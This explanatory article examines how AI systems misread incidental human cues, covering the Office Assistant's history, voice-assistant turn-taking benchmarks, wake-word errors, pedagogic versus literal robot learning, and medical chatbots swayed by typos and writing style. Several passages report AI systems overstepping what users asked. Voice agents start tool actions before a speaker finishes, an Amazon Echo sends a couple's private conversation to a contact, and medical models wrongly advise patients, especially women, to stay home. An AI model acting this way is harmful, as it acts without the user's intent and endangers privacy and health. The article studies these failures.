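Microsoft researchers faced the same problem with silent users. In 1993 they began the Lumière project, which tried to infer from people's behaviour in Excel what they were trying to do and whether they needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes how the researchers began by giving this job to human experts. The experts sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen and typed advice, while the user believed the advice came from an experimental help system.

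The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain. Wrong advice did harm because users took it seriously and began experimenting with whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert then saw them using the feature, concluded that the guess had been right, and gave more similar advice. The experts eventually learned to say less and to phrase their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

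Horvitz and colleagues noted that the experts had judged that a user might need help when the user opened one menu after another, stopped suddenly after a period of activity, undid a command, or closed a dialog box without using it. The researchers treated this incidental behaviour as symptoms. They built a Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to link causes to their possible effects, and asked experts to estimate the probabilities. In this network, needing help makes a pause more likely, but so does a distraction unrelated to the task.

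Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users would welcome help at a given moment. Of these, 60% pause, compared with 30% of other users, who may pause because the telephone rings, for example. A pause then raises the probability that a user would welcome help from 10% to only 18%. Now suppose that half of those who would welcome help have also just searched through several menus, compared with 5% of the others. If searching and pausing are unrelated within each group, the two together raise the probability to 69%.

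The prototype also gave each observation less weight as the user did other things, and it could adjust what counted as a long pause to suit the user's normal working speed. When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold, which the user could set, the prototype offered advice in a small window. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed.

In January 1997 Microsoft released Office 97 with the Office Assistant, an animated character whose best-known form was a paper clip. It covered far more subjects than the Lumière prototype, with up to thousands of possible user goals in each program. But it kept no lasting record of a user's experience, looked only at the last few actions, and ignored those actions when the user typed a question. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it also left out the part of Lumière that decided when to offer help, so the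 inferred advice appeared only when the user asked for it.

So the model of pauses and menu searches can't be what made the Office Assistant notorious for interrupting people. Horvitz later explained on the project's web page that the Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to bring the character forward with tips, and that the researchers had worried this would distract people. The most famous tip appeared when somebody began a document with "Dear" and a name, and the character said the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help.

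The Office Assistant was usually right that a user who typed "Dear" was writing a letter. But people who don't need help with a letter also begin with "Dear", so the word hardly changes the odds that somebody wants help. The Office Assistant treated it as a sign that they did. Lumière addressed this problem by separately estimating whether the user wanted help, and Horvitz later proposed a rule for when such an offer justifies the interruption.

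### Deciding that a speaker has finished

The simplest way for a voice assistant to decide that someone has finished speaking is to wait for a fixed length of silence. A short limit cuts people off mid-sentence, and a long one delays every reply. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with a half-second limit by playing it 30 sentences, each with a 1.5-second silence in the middle. The system treated every silence as the end of the user's turn. A two-second limit would have prevented this but delayed every reply by another 1.5 seconds.

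People don't normally wait for silence before they speak. *TurnBench* (2026) reports that in human conversation the next speaker typically starts about 0.15 seconds before the last one has finished. Listeners can do this because they predict the end of a sentence from its words and intonation. Someone who hears "I'd like a flight to" knows the sentence is unfinished, however long the silence after it.

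Newer detectors use this information. One test set described in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) tests whether a system can sort speech into complete turns, incomplete turns, requests to wait, and backchannels, which are sounds such as "uh-huh" that show a listener is following. Many recent assistants have no separate detector. They are full-duplex, meaning that one model listens and speaks at the same time, and it decides whether to wait or answer as part of generating speech.

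### How well current systems handle pauses

Full-Duplex-Bench, released in 2025, was the best-known early test of such systems. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), it plays a system 353 speech samples, most of them real recordings, in which the user merely pauses, and counts how often the system takes the turn. Other parts cover backchannels, interruptions and the ordinary end of a turn. In a similar test, *FLEXI* (2025), every model but one took the turn in about 90% of pauses.

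He and colleagues tested newer systems in August and September 2026, including two from OpenAI (GPT-Live and GPT-Realtime-2.1) and one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live). They gave each system about 30 items of each kind, all with synthetic voices. The table gives the share of items each system passed.

| System | Waited through the user's pause | Continued properly after "ok" or "mhm" | Answered a new request that interrupted it |
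|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 77% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 87% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Half-second silence limit | 0% | 100% | 23% |

The system with the silence limit scored perfectly on "ok" and "mhm" only because it doesn't listen while it speaks, which is also why it did so badly when interrupted.

GPT-Live's score for pauses is misleading for a different reason. Its audio reached the testers about 1.5 seconds late, and the artificial pauses were also 1.5 seconds long. By the server's clock, which He and colleagues could read only for this system, GPT-Live had started speaking in 28 of the 30 pauses. Because of the network delay, most of these premature replies arrived after the user had resumed or finished speaking. Some corrected the user's grammar without being asked ("You don't need a comma"). The researchers had instructed the system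 to correct grammar on request, which may have made it more likely to speak.

Current models did much better in a larger test with many real recordings. In *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent in 99.8% of the cases in which it should have waited, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 98.0%. The two tests used different recordings and settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Some of this success may again be due to slowness, because a system that is slow to answer everything will rarely interrupt a pause. When the user had finished, GPT-Realtime-2.1 began a proper answer within the required time in only 27.5% of cases, and Gemini in 38.3%.

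Dong and colleagues also checked whether the eventual reply took account of what the user said around the pause. When the systems had waited, GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed this check 95.7% of the time and xAI's Grok Voice 74.3%, so a system can wait and still answer only part of the request.

An assistant that can use tools may act too soon, as well as annoy people by speaking too soon. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests in ordinary surroundings, with their pauses, fillers and changes of mind. The assistants tested could search for flights, change payments and exchange goods through simulated services. One speaker asked for a flight to Rome, then changed the destination to Milan. Gemini 3.1 searched for Rome, starting more than two seconds before the speaker had finished.

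Grok made at least one such early call in 41.6% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime in 10.8%. Starting early is harmless, and saves time, if the system only looks something up and can discard the result. It is much more dangerous if the system books a ticket. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of the requests in which speakers corrected themselves, the best result of the six systems. The worst system, which transcribed the speech and then passed the text to a language model, completed 18%. It sometimes finished the transcript before the correction arrived, so the correction never reached the language model.

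All these systems have to learn how long people usually pause, and people who stutter may pause longer or in unusual places. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), by Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple, surveyed 61 people who stutter, who reported that speech systems often cut them off or misunderstood them. The researchers then collected recordings from 91 people who stutter and adapted an existing speech recogniser, partly by changing how it decided that a speaker had finished. The adapted recogniser cut people off 79% less often and got 9.9% of words wrong, down from 25.4%.

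A single longer time limit wouldn't solve the problem for everyone. *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that some people who stutter sound fluent because they replace every word they expect to get stuck on, while a speaker who pauses on purpose can appear to stutter. The same silence is therefore more likely to mislead an assistant with some speakers than with others. An assistant could learn a user's normal pace, as Lumière did with commands in Excel, or let the user set how long it waits.

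### Speech meant for somebody else

Users also speak to other people while an assistant is listening. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by playing speech over an assistant's answer. In some recordings the user interrupted with a new request, and in others the user spoke to somebody else ("Hey Grandma, I'm fine"). OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime answered 78% of the interruptions, more than any other system, but it also answered 91% of the remarks meant for other people. Amazon's Nova Sonic answered only 10% of those remarks, but only 24% of the interruptions.

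These models date from 2024 and 2025, but some of their successors had the same problem. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers telephoned voice agents with 278 customer-service tasks. The callers coughed, said "mm-hmm" and sometimes spoke to someone else in the room.

| Provider of the voice agent | Responded when it should | Ignored coughs, "mm-hmm" and speech to others |
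|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 6% |
| xAI | 83% | 57% |
| Google | 69% | 54% |

OpenAI's agent never missed a request, largely because it treated almost every sound as a request. Ray and colleagues also added these noises and real interruptions to otherwise clear calls to a shop. The share of tasks completed fell from 71% to 57% for OpenAI's agent and from 45% to 33% for Google's, but rose slightly for xAI's, from 48% to 52%.

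Whether the assistant is speaking also matters. In Dong and colleagues' test, while the user was talking, GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent through 93.5% of the speech that wasn't meant for it. But when it was speaking and should have carried on, it did so only 57.2% of the time. It apparently takes less evidence to make the model stop talking than to make it start. This is a sensible default, since stopping for a cough wastes a few seconds, while talking over "no, cancel that" may lead the assistant to do something the user has forbidden.

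### Accidental activation

Smart speakers limit the problem with a wake word, such as "Alexa". A small program on the device listens for it continuously, and the device sends speech to the company's servers only after detecting it. Saying the wake word is a clear signal of intent, but speakers can mistake similar-sounding words for it. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Daniel Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television, twice, to smart speakers in the United States and Britain. Some speakers activated by mistake as often as 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times per 10,000 words.

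A rate of 0.95 accidental activations an hour is tiny per word, but people say and hear many words that aren't commands. If a family had the television on for four hours a day and gave its speaker four commands, nearly half of the activations would be accidental at that rate. The share was lower but still considerable in a set of real recordings. In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings that a contractor had leaked, and in 153 of them nobody had said the wake words. These recordings may not have been typical.

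A mistaken activation usually ends when the device finds no command in what follows. In May 2018 the Seattle television station KIRO reported a case in Portland, Oregon, in which it didn't. A couple were talking at home about hardwood floors when their Amazon Echo recorded them and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees, who telephoned to warn them. Amazon explained that the device had made a series of mistakes:

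1. It mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa".
2. It interpreted the next words as a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud who should receive the message, and matched something in the conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether the name was correct, and mistook something else the couple said for "right".

The wife said that she had heard no such questions. Amazon called the chain of events unlikely. If the four mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, they would all occur together once in 100 million conversations. But the first mistake made the others more likely, because the Echo then processed the couple's speech as a command, then a name, and then a yes or no, and they kept saying words that it could match to each. If the first mistake still had a probability of 1% but each later one had a probability of 10%, the whole chain would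 occur once in 100,000 conversations, which is often enough to happen repeatedly across millions of homes.

The Echo asked for confirmation, which is the usual remedy when a system is unsure what somebody wants. This didn't help because the device took the answer from the same conversation it had misunderstood. A more literal or more pragmatic interpretation of the words wouldn't have helped much either, since both assume that the couple were talking to the Echo. A request to tap a button on a phone would have worked better, because people rarely do that by accident while talking to each other.

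Accidental recordings have also led to lawsuits. In a settlement made public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that its assistant Siri had activated by mistake and recorded private conversations. A year later Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In 2019, after reports that contractors were listening to some Siri recordings, Apple had stopped keeping the audio by default and asked users to opt in if they were willing to let it use their recordings. The change reduced the harm a mistaken activation could do, though it didn't make Siri better at recognising its wake word.

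## Robots that treat a demonstration as a lesson

A robot can learn what somebody wants by watching them do a task. In the experiment with keys and trays, the judges knew that a designer had arranged each room to help them, but a robot usually can't tell whether the person it is watching is giving a lesson or just getting the job done. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption is safer.

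### A walk on the pavement

In one example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also cross the grass. It watches a person walk to a destination. If the grass is off limits, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed and both routes are equally good, someone who only wants to get there is equally likely to take either, but someone who wants to teach the robot will cross the grass to show that it is allowed.

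Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person was simply walking now puts the probability at one in three. A robot that assumes the person was teaching puts it at zero, since a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was in fact simply walking, the second robot has read too much into the walk and may keep off the grass permanently because of one incidental choice. The first robot is wrong if the person was teaching, because it is still unsure after a clear demonstration.

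Milli and Dragan define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot. Write *r* for a reward function, which scores how well an outcome matches what the person wants, and *d* for a demonstration. If every reward function is equally likely at the start, the definitions are as follows:

1. The literal human pursues the goal directly, with occasional mistakes, so better demonstrations are more likely: $p_0^H(d \mid r) \propto \exp(r(d))$.
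2. The literal robot assumes a literal human and works backwards: $p_0^R(r \mid d) \propto p_0^H(d \mid r)$.
3. The pedagogic human favours demonstrations that lead the literal robot to the right answer: $p_1^H(d \mid r) \propto p_0^R(r \mid d)$.
4. The pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic human and works backwards: $p_1^R(r \mid d) \propto p_1^H(d \mid r)$.

Each robot then guesses the most probable reward function. The steps resemble those of the rational speech act model, with demonstrations in place of words. The pedagogic robot, which some researchers call the pragmatic robot, interprets behaviour pragmatically.

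### Which wrong assumption costs more

Let *U*(*H*, *R*) be the payoff when human *H* works with robot *R*. It can be the accuracy of the robot's guess or the value of what the robot does afterwards, as long as both parties want it to be high. With 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic, Milli and Dragan proved that the pairs rank as follows, from worst to best:

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

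The proof takes three lines:

1. *R*₁ is the best possible response to *H*₁, so *U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀).
2. *H*₁ does at least as well as *H*₀ when the robot is *R*₀, so *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀).
3. *R*₀ is the best possible response to *H*₀, so *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁).

The grass example illustrates the ranking with numbers. Suppose the grass is allowed half the time, and the robot's penalty is the square of the difference between the probability it gives that the grass is allowed and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if not).

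| Human | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

The last figure is the highest because a literal human takes the pavement in half the cases where the grass is allowed, which is a quarter of all cases. In each of these, the pedagogic robot is certain of the wrong answer.

The literal robot is the cautious choice under this ranking, because its worst result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. Which robot does better on average depends on how many people are teaching. With these penalties, the pedagogic robot does better if more than 60% of people are teaching. The ranking also allows ties. If the robots only had to say whether the grass was more likely to be allowed or forbidden, both would say "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement, and would do equally well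 with any given person.

The proof also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that real people match one of the two descriptions and that a person who tries to teach the literal robot does not make things worse.

### The test with real teachers

For human data, Milli and Dragan used routes that 60 people had taken through small grids in an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. The other tiles were orange, purple or cyan, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own route. The others learned that another person would see their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. Participants with this reason to teach more often visited several safe colours and walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

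Both robots then had to infer from the routes which colours were safe. As expected from the proof, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The pedagogic robot should have done best of all with people who were teaching, but it was slightly less accurate with them than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. So the problem was that real teachers differ from the model, even with the settings that best matched these same participants.

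One explanation is that some of the people asked to teach weren't really teaching. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of them, whereas the literal model fit better for 89.7% of those not asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70.0% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

Another model assumed that each person acts as a teacher only some of the time. The single mixture that best fitted the whole group was half teaching and half not, and the pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who behaved this way. When each simulated person instead had the mixture that best fitted one real participant, accuracy again fell to 90%.

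However, at 90% the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one. Differences between individuals therefore explain part of its poor performance with real people, but not why it was no longer the more accurate of the two. Milli and Dragan attributed the rest to other, unknown ways people differ from the model.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan tried this with the half-and-half model, which predicted the would-be teachers' routes far better. They then used a small abstract example to show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and yet worse at inferring goals.

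Suppose that nine people each have one of two goals, A or B, and take one of three routes:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models give people with goal A a 2/3 probability of taking route 1 and a 1/3 probability of taking route 2. For goal B, the first model gives route 2 a probability of 1/3 and route 3 a probability of 2/3, which exactly matches how often the six people took each route. The second model reverses these probabilities. The first therefore predicts better, giving the recorded routes four times the probability that the second does.

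Now each model has to infer the goals from the routes, starting from even odds. Routes 1 and 3 each identify the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three people on route 2 matter. The first model considers route 2 equally likely under either goal and gives each person's true goal a probability of 1/2. For all three people together, that is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second model considers route 2 twice as likely under goal B, so it gives a probability of 1/3 to the one person with goal A and 2/3 to each of the two with goal B. The product is (1/3)(2/3)², or about 0.148, so the worse predictor is better at inferring goals. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, apparently by mistake. That would give 0.099 and reverse the result.)

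The second model does better because two errors cancel out. Both models start from even odds, although goal B is twice as common as goal A among the nine people. The second model also exaggerates how often people with goal B take route 2, which happens to correct for the even odds. If both started from the true proportions, the first would score 0.148 and the second 0.128. The example therefore proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but not that this is what went wrong in the grids. It is still a reason to test systems on whether they infer what people wanted, and not only on whether they predict what people do, which is the only test for many recommender systems.

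### The case for the pedagogic robot

The argument for pedagogic robots begins with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which proposed a formal game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The paper proves that acting as if alone is not, in general, the human's best strategy, because a robot that understands the goal can help more. A person who knows this has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to expect teaching.

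*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) presents a solution to this game and tests it in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. The literal robot assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and never infers that she wants soup. The pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach at that point, so she must want soup, and they finish the meal together.

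With four possible recipes, the pedagogic robot and a human who was teaching it cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal robot and a human who didn't consider what the robot was learning. When the simulated humans made many more mistakes, the rates fell to 29% and 24%, so the advantage depends on people choosing their actions fairly carefully. Milli and Dragan also count work by Dhruv Malik and colleagues (2018) on solving such games more efficiently as an effort to make robots more pedagogic.

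But Fisac and colleagues compared only matched pairs, roughly *U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) and *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀), so they did not test the pedagogic robot with a person who isn't teaching. If the cook had stopped because the phone rang, the robot would have interpreted the pause the same way and started on the soup.

More recently, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The human wants a shape that requires the next block to go at the side. The robot assigns a higher probability to an L, for which the next block could go either at the side or on top.

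If the robot first gives the human's shape a probability of *b*, then after seeing a block placed at the side, a literal robot raises this to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 25%, the new figure is 40%, so the robot still expects an L and builds one. If the human puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants an L. Whenever *b* is below one-third, no move the human makes on that turn will prevent the wrong shape. The pedagogic robot avoids this by reasoning that somebody who wanted an L would have put the block on top to make that clear.

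Lazarski and Fisac address the objection that pedagogic robots depend too much on their assumptions about people. They argue that a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not those assumptions are accurate. This helps people who know how the robot interprets each move. But when someone doesn't know, the same responsiveness makes the robot treat their careless choices as instructions.

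Suppose that 75% of people want an L, and the robot knows this. The literal robot ignores what the human does and builds an L for everyone, so it is right 75% of the time whether or not people are teaching. The pedagogic robot is always right with people who are teaching. With people who pay no attention to what it is learning, it is right only 62.5% of the time, because half of those who want an L happen to start at the side. Overall, it is right more often than the literal robot if more than a third of people are teaching, a much lower threshold than in the grass example.

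A system can also avoid making one assumption about everything a person does. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, built a model of an observer who watches a human and a robot in a maze of locked doors. The human wants one of four coloured gems and may tell the robot something like "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" For each possible goal *g*, the observer multiplies three things:

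$$P(g \mid \text{instruction}, \text{actions}) \propto P(g)\;P(\text{instruction} \mid g)\;P(\text{actions} \mid g)$$

The model assumes that the human chose the words to tell the robot about the plan. It assumes only that the actions are a reasonably efficient way to reach the gem, so it treats each step through the maze as evidence of the plan, not as an attempt to teach the robot.

In a test with 120 people, the model's judgements had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human observers, and instructions made it possible to identify the goal sooner. But words are easy to distinguish from actions in such a maze, where people never misspeak and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. A robot using the method would still have to decide whether an action such as a push was meant to tell it something.

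### Unintended lessons from a push

Robot arms that work near people traditionally treat a push as a disturbance. They give way and then return to their planned path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that a push is information about how the robot should do its task. If someone pushes a cup-carrying arm down towards the table, the arm should keep the cup low from then on.

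In Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the robot describes a path by a few features, such as its length, the cup's height above the table and the cup's angle. Each feature has a weight, which says how much it matters. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot works out what path the push suggests and compares its features, Φ(ξ_h), with those of its own path, Φ(ξ_r). It then updates its estimate θ of the weights:

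$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

In a first study, ten people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop. They needed less force and less time when the arm learned from their pushes than when it treated the pushes as disturbances. On a seven-point scale for how well the arm understood them, they gave the learning arm 5.1 and the other 1.7. Ignoring every push would therefore be a bad way to avoid reading too much into them.

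But people can't easily change one aspect of a jointed arm's motion without changing others. Someone who pushes a cup down may also tilt it, and the formula treats the tilt as deliberate. The robot then learns to carry the cup at an angle, and the person has to push again to correct it.

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to change one thing. The robot updates only the feature that the push changed most. If a push changes the height by 0.3 and the angle by 0.1, on comparable scales, the robot learns only about the height.

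They first tested this with a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it learned from everything, and 3.56 when it learned one feature at a time. With a simulated person who made no such mistakes, the two methods performed identically.

The results were less clear with twelve real people. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, learning one feature at a time gave the robot a better estimate of what they wanted. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle from accidental changes but learned the height less accurately. This is probably because the largest change isn't always the intended one. If a push meant to lower the cup tilts it even more, the robot learns about the tilt and discards the change in height, which the person intended.

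In both tasks, learning one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they didn't spend significantly less time on corrections or use significantly less force. The experimenters had told them which method the robot was using, which may have affected how they pushed.

The method still assumes that the person's reason for pushing is among the features the robot represents. If someone pushes the arm aside because it is blocking their view of the television, a robot that represents only heights and angles will settle on the closest explanation in those terms. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this problem if the robot only compares its explanations with one another and never checks whether any of them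 is right.

### Language models that expect people to be rational

The pedagogic robot overestimates how often people act in order to inform it. A language model can make a related mistake by overestimating how well people choose. If a shopper buys the more expensive of two similar jars because it was nearer, the model may take the purchase as evidence of the shopper's taste.

In 2024 experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o expected people to choose gambles far more rationally than they do. Of the models tested, the more capable ones generally made this assumption more strongly. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between a model's predictions and maximising expected value was 0.57 for the smaller Llama 3 model, 0.80 for the larger one and 0.94 for GPT-4o. Without such reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.28, but it also predicted people's actual choices less accurately,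 with a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61.

Liu and colleagues suggested that training text may be the cause, because editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from books and articles. The researchers did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models overestimated others more than people do.

Later research on how models themselves choose has had mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason before answering take the option with the higher expected gain unless told otherwise, though much of the analysis used one small model. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

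*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested how twelve models, including GPT 5.4, chose between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the situation suggested pleasure, such as buying a treat, as when it suggested a routine purchase. People's choices shift in the same direction, but most of the models did not change how they weighed price and quality the way people do.

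These three studies measured the models' own choices, so they don't settle whether current models still overestimate how well people choose. A model could always take the better gamble and still correctly predict that many people won't.

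## Typos and writing style in messages to medical language models

Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot about a rash she has had "for a few dyas". She didn't misspell the word on purpose, and a doctor would read it as "days" and ignore the error. If the typo changes the chatbot's advice, the model may have treated it as evidence about her or her illness, or the typo may just have made the message harder to process.

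### The patient-message study

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same, and checked whether language models changed their advice. They used 61 questions from invented cancer patients, each with a summary of the patient's record, and 147 questions from a Reddit forum where clinicians answer the public. They left out conditions such as ovarian cancer, where the patient's gender matters.

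Four models replied to each message as if they were the patient's doctor: OpenAI's GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. All four are now old. The smaller Llama 3 then extracted the answers to three yes-or-no questions from each reply:

1. Should the patient manage the problem at home?
2. Should the patient see a clinician in person?
3. Does the patient need a test, a scan, a referral or some other medical resource?

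Clinicians' answers were available for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the forum questions. Language models often vary their answers even when the message stays the same, so the researchers asked about the unaltered messages more than once and subtracted that variation. The table gives their results for the question about managing at home, averaged over the four models, in percentage points above the rate for repeated, unaltered messages.

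| Alteration | Example or method | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | "male" for "female" | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | "they" for "she" | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain language | "I think", "maybe" | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Colourful language | "Oh god", "really" | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Exclamation marks | in place of full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 |
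| Typos | letters inserted or replaced at 3% of positions | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Lower case | whole text | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Capitals | whole text | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions". This misdescribes the paper's main result, which is an average rise of 7.3 percentage points in how often the advice changed at all, including changes towards more care. Changes towards managing at home rose by 4.6 points on average, and those that contradicted the clinicians rose by 4.1. (The plain averages of the nine rows are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6, so the reported averages are apparently weighted.) None of these figures is a relative increase. For example, if a model changed its advice on 20% of messages when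 asked twice, a rise of 7.3 points would bring this to 27.3%.

Colourful language had the largest effect on all these measures, and it also produced 5.9 points more wrong changes to "manage at home". Typos increased those changes by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. If both columns count the same messages, as the paper's definitions suggest, about six of the seven extra points for typos were changes towards more care.

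A further test with the models' random variation switched off is hard to interpret. The researchers reported that the advice changed in 24% of cases on average, but their table also lists 24% for unaltered messages, which should have produced no changes.

With extra spaces inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. This figure is presumably in percentage points too, since the charts subtract one group's rate from the other's. The models changed their advice about whether to see a clinician more often for women under most alterations, and they wrongly advised women against a visit more often than men. They changed their advice about managing at home more often for men, but wrongly told women to stay at home more often.

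The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. No model was right more than 60% of the time, yet the advice still differed between patients a model took to be men and those it took to be women. This could be bias based on the guessed gender, but the models had to guess from the illness and the wording, so the two groups may also have differed medically.

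In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 mostly exam-style cases. The alterations lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when a model received a written case and 7.6 points when it had to question a simulated patient over several turns. The losses were nearly equal, although Gourabathina and colleagues described the problem as worse in conversation.

### Comparing models with clinicians

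These changes would matter less if clinicians changed their advice just as often. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 original and altered cases to 36 medical students and four models (again GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a version of Palmyra-Med). Three students judged each case, and none saw two versions of the same case. The alterations included gender, uncertain language and colourful language, but not typos.

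The students recommended managing at home about 37% more often than the models, which must mean percentage points, since the models' rate was close to zero. The researchers also concluded that changes in gender and style affected the students less than the models. They based this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the altered one.

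That measure penalizes a model that almost always gives the same answer. A model that answers "no" for every patient scores zero, although it never changes its advice. A student who answers "yes" for half the patients and then reverses 10% of the answers of each kind scores about 0.53 bits. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect how rarely they recommended managing at home.

The students weren't always steadier than the models. When GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation and then summarized it, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and medical resources 20% less often, while the models' overall recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms, so the students may have been responding to a real loss of information.

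*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians, who had an average of 12 years' experience, with five models that are no longer current. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority on 91.7% of the original questions, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its score fell by 10.1 points when the questions used colourful language.

Some of that loss might come from rewrites that altered the medical content, so the researchers looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across the alterations, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The physicians' scores rose by 0.8, but choosing the cases this way makes the physicians look consistent. The models still changed their advice in cases where the physicians as a group did not.

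In the second study, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altering the messages often made this worse. In the first study, the alterations had led to less care on average. This difference suggests that a writing style has no fixed meaning for language models, although the two studies also used different models and asked the questions differently.

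### Three possible explanations

A changed answer doesn't show that a model treated a typo as meaningful. The typo may have broken a word into fragments that the model processes badly. The model may instead have learned to associate a writing style with a kind of person or a level of severity, for instance dramatic writing with a tendency to exaggerate. Or it may have inferred what the writer wants, such as a quick answer if they seem to be typing in a hurry.

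When typos break words into fragments, a model may fail to read the message correctly, but this isn't over-reading because the model draws no conclusion about the writer. When a model has learned to associate a writing style with certain kinds of writer, it treats the style as a symptom, and it over-reads if it concludes more than the style supports. The model treats the style as something like a signal only when it uses the style to infer what the writer wants.

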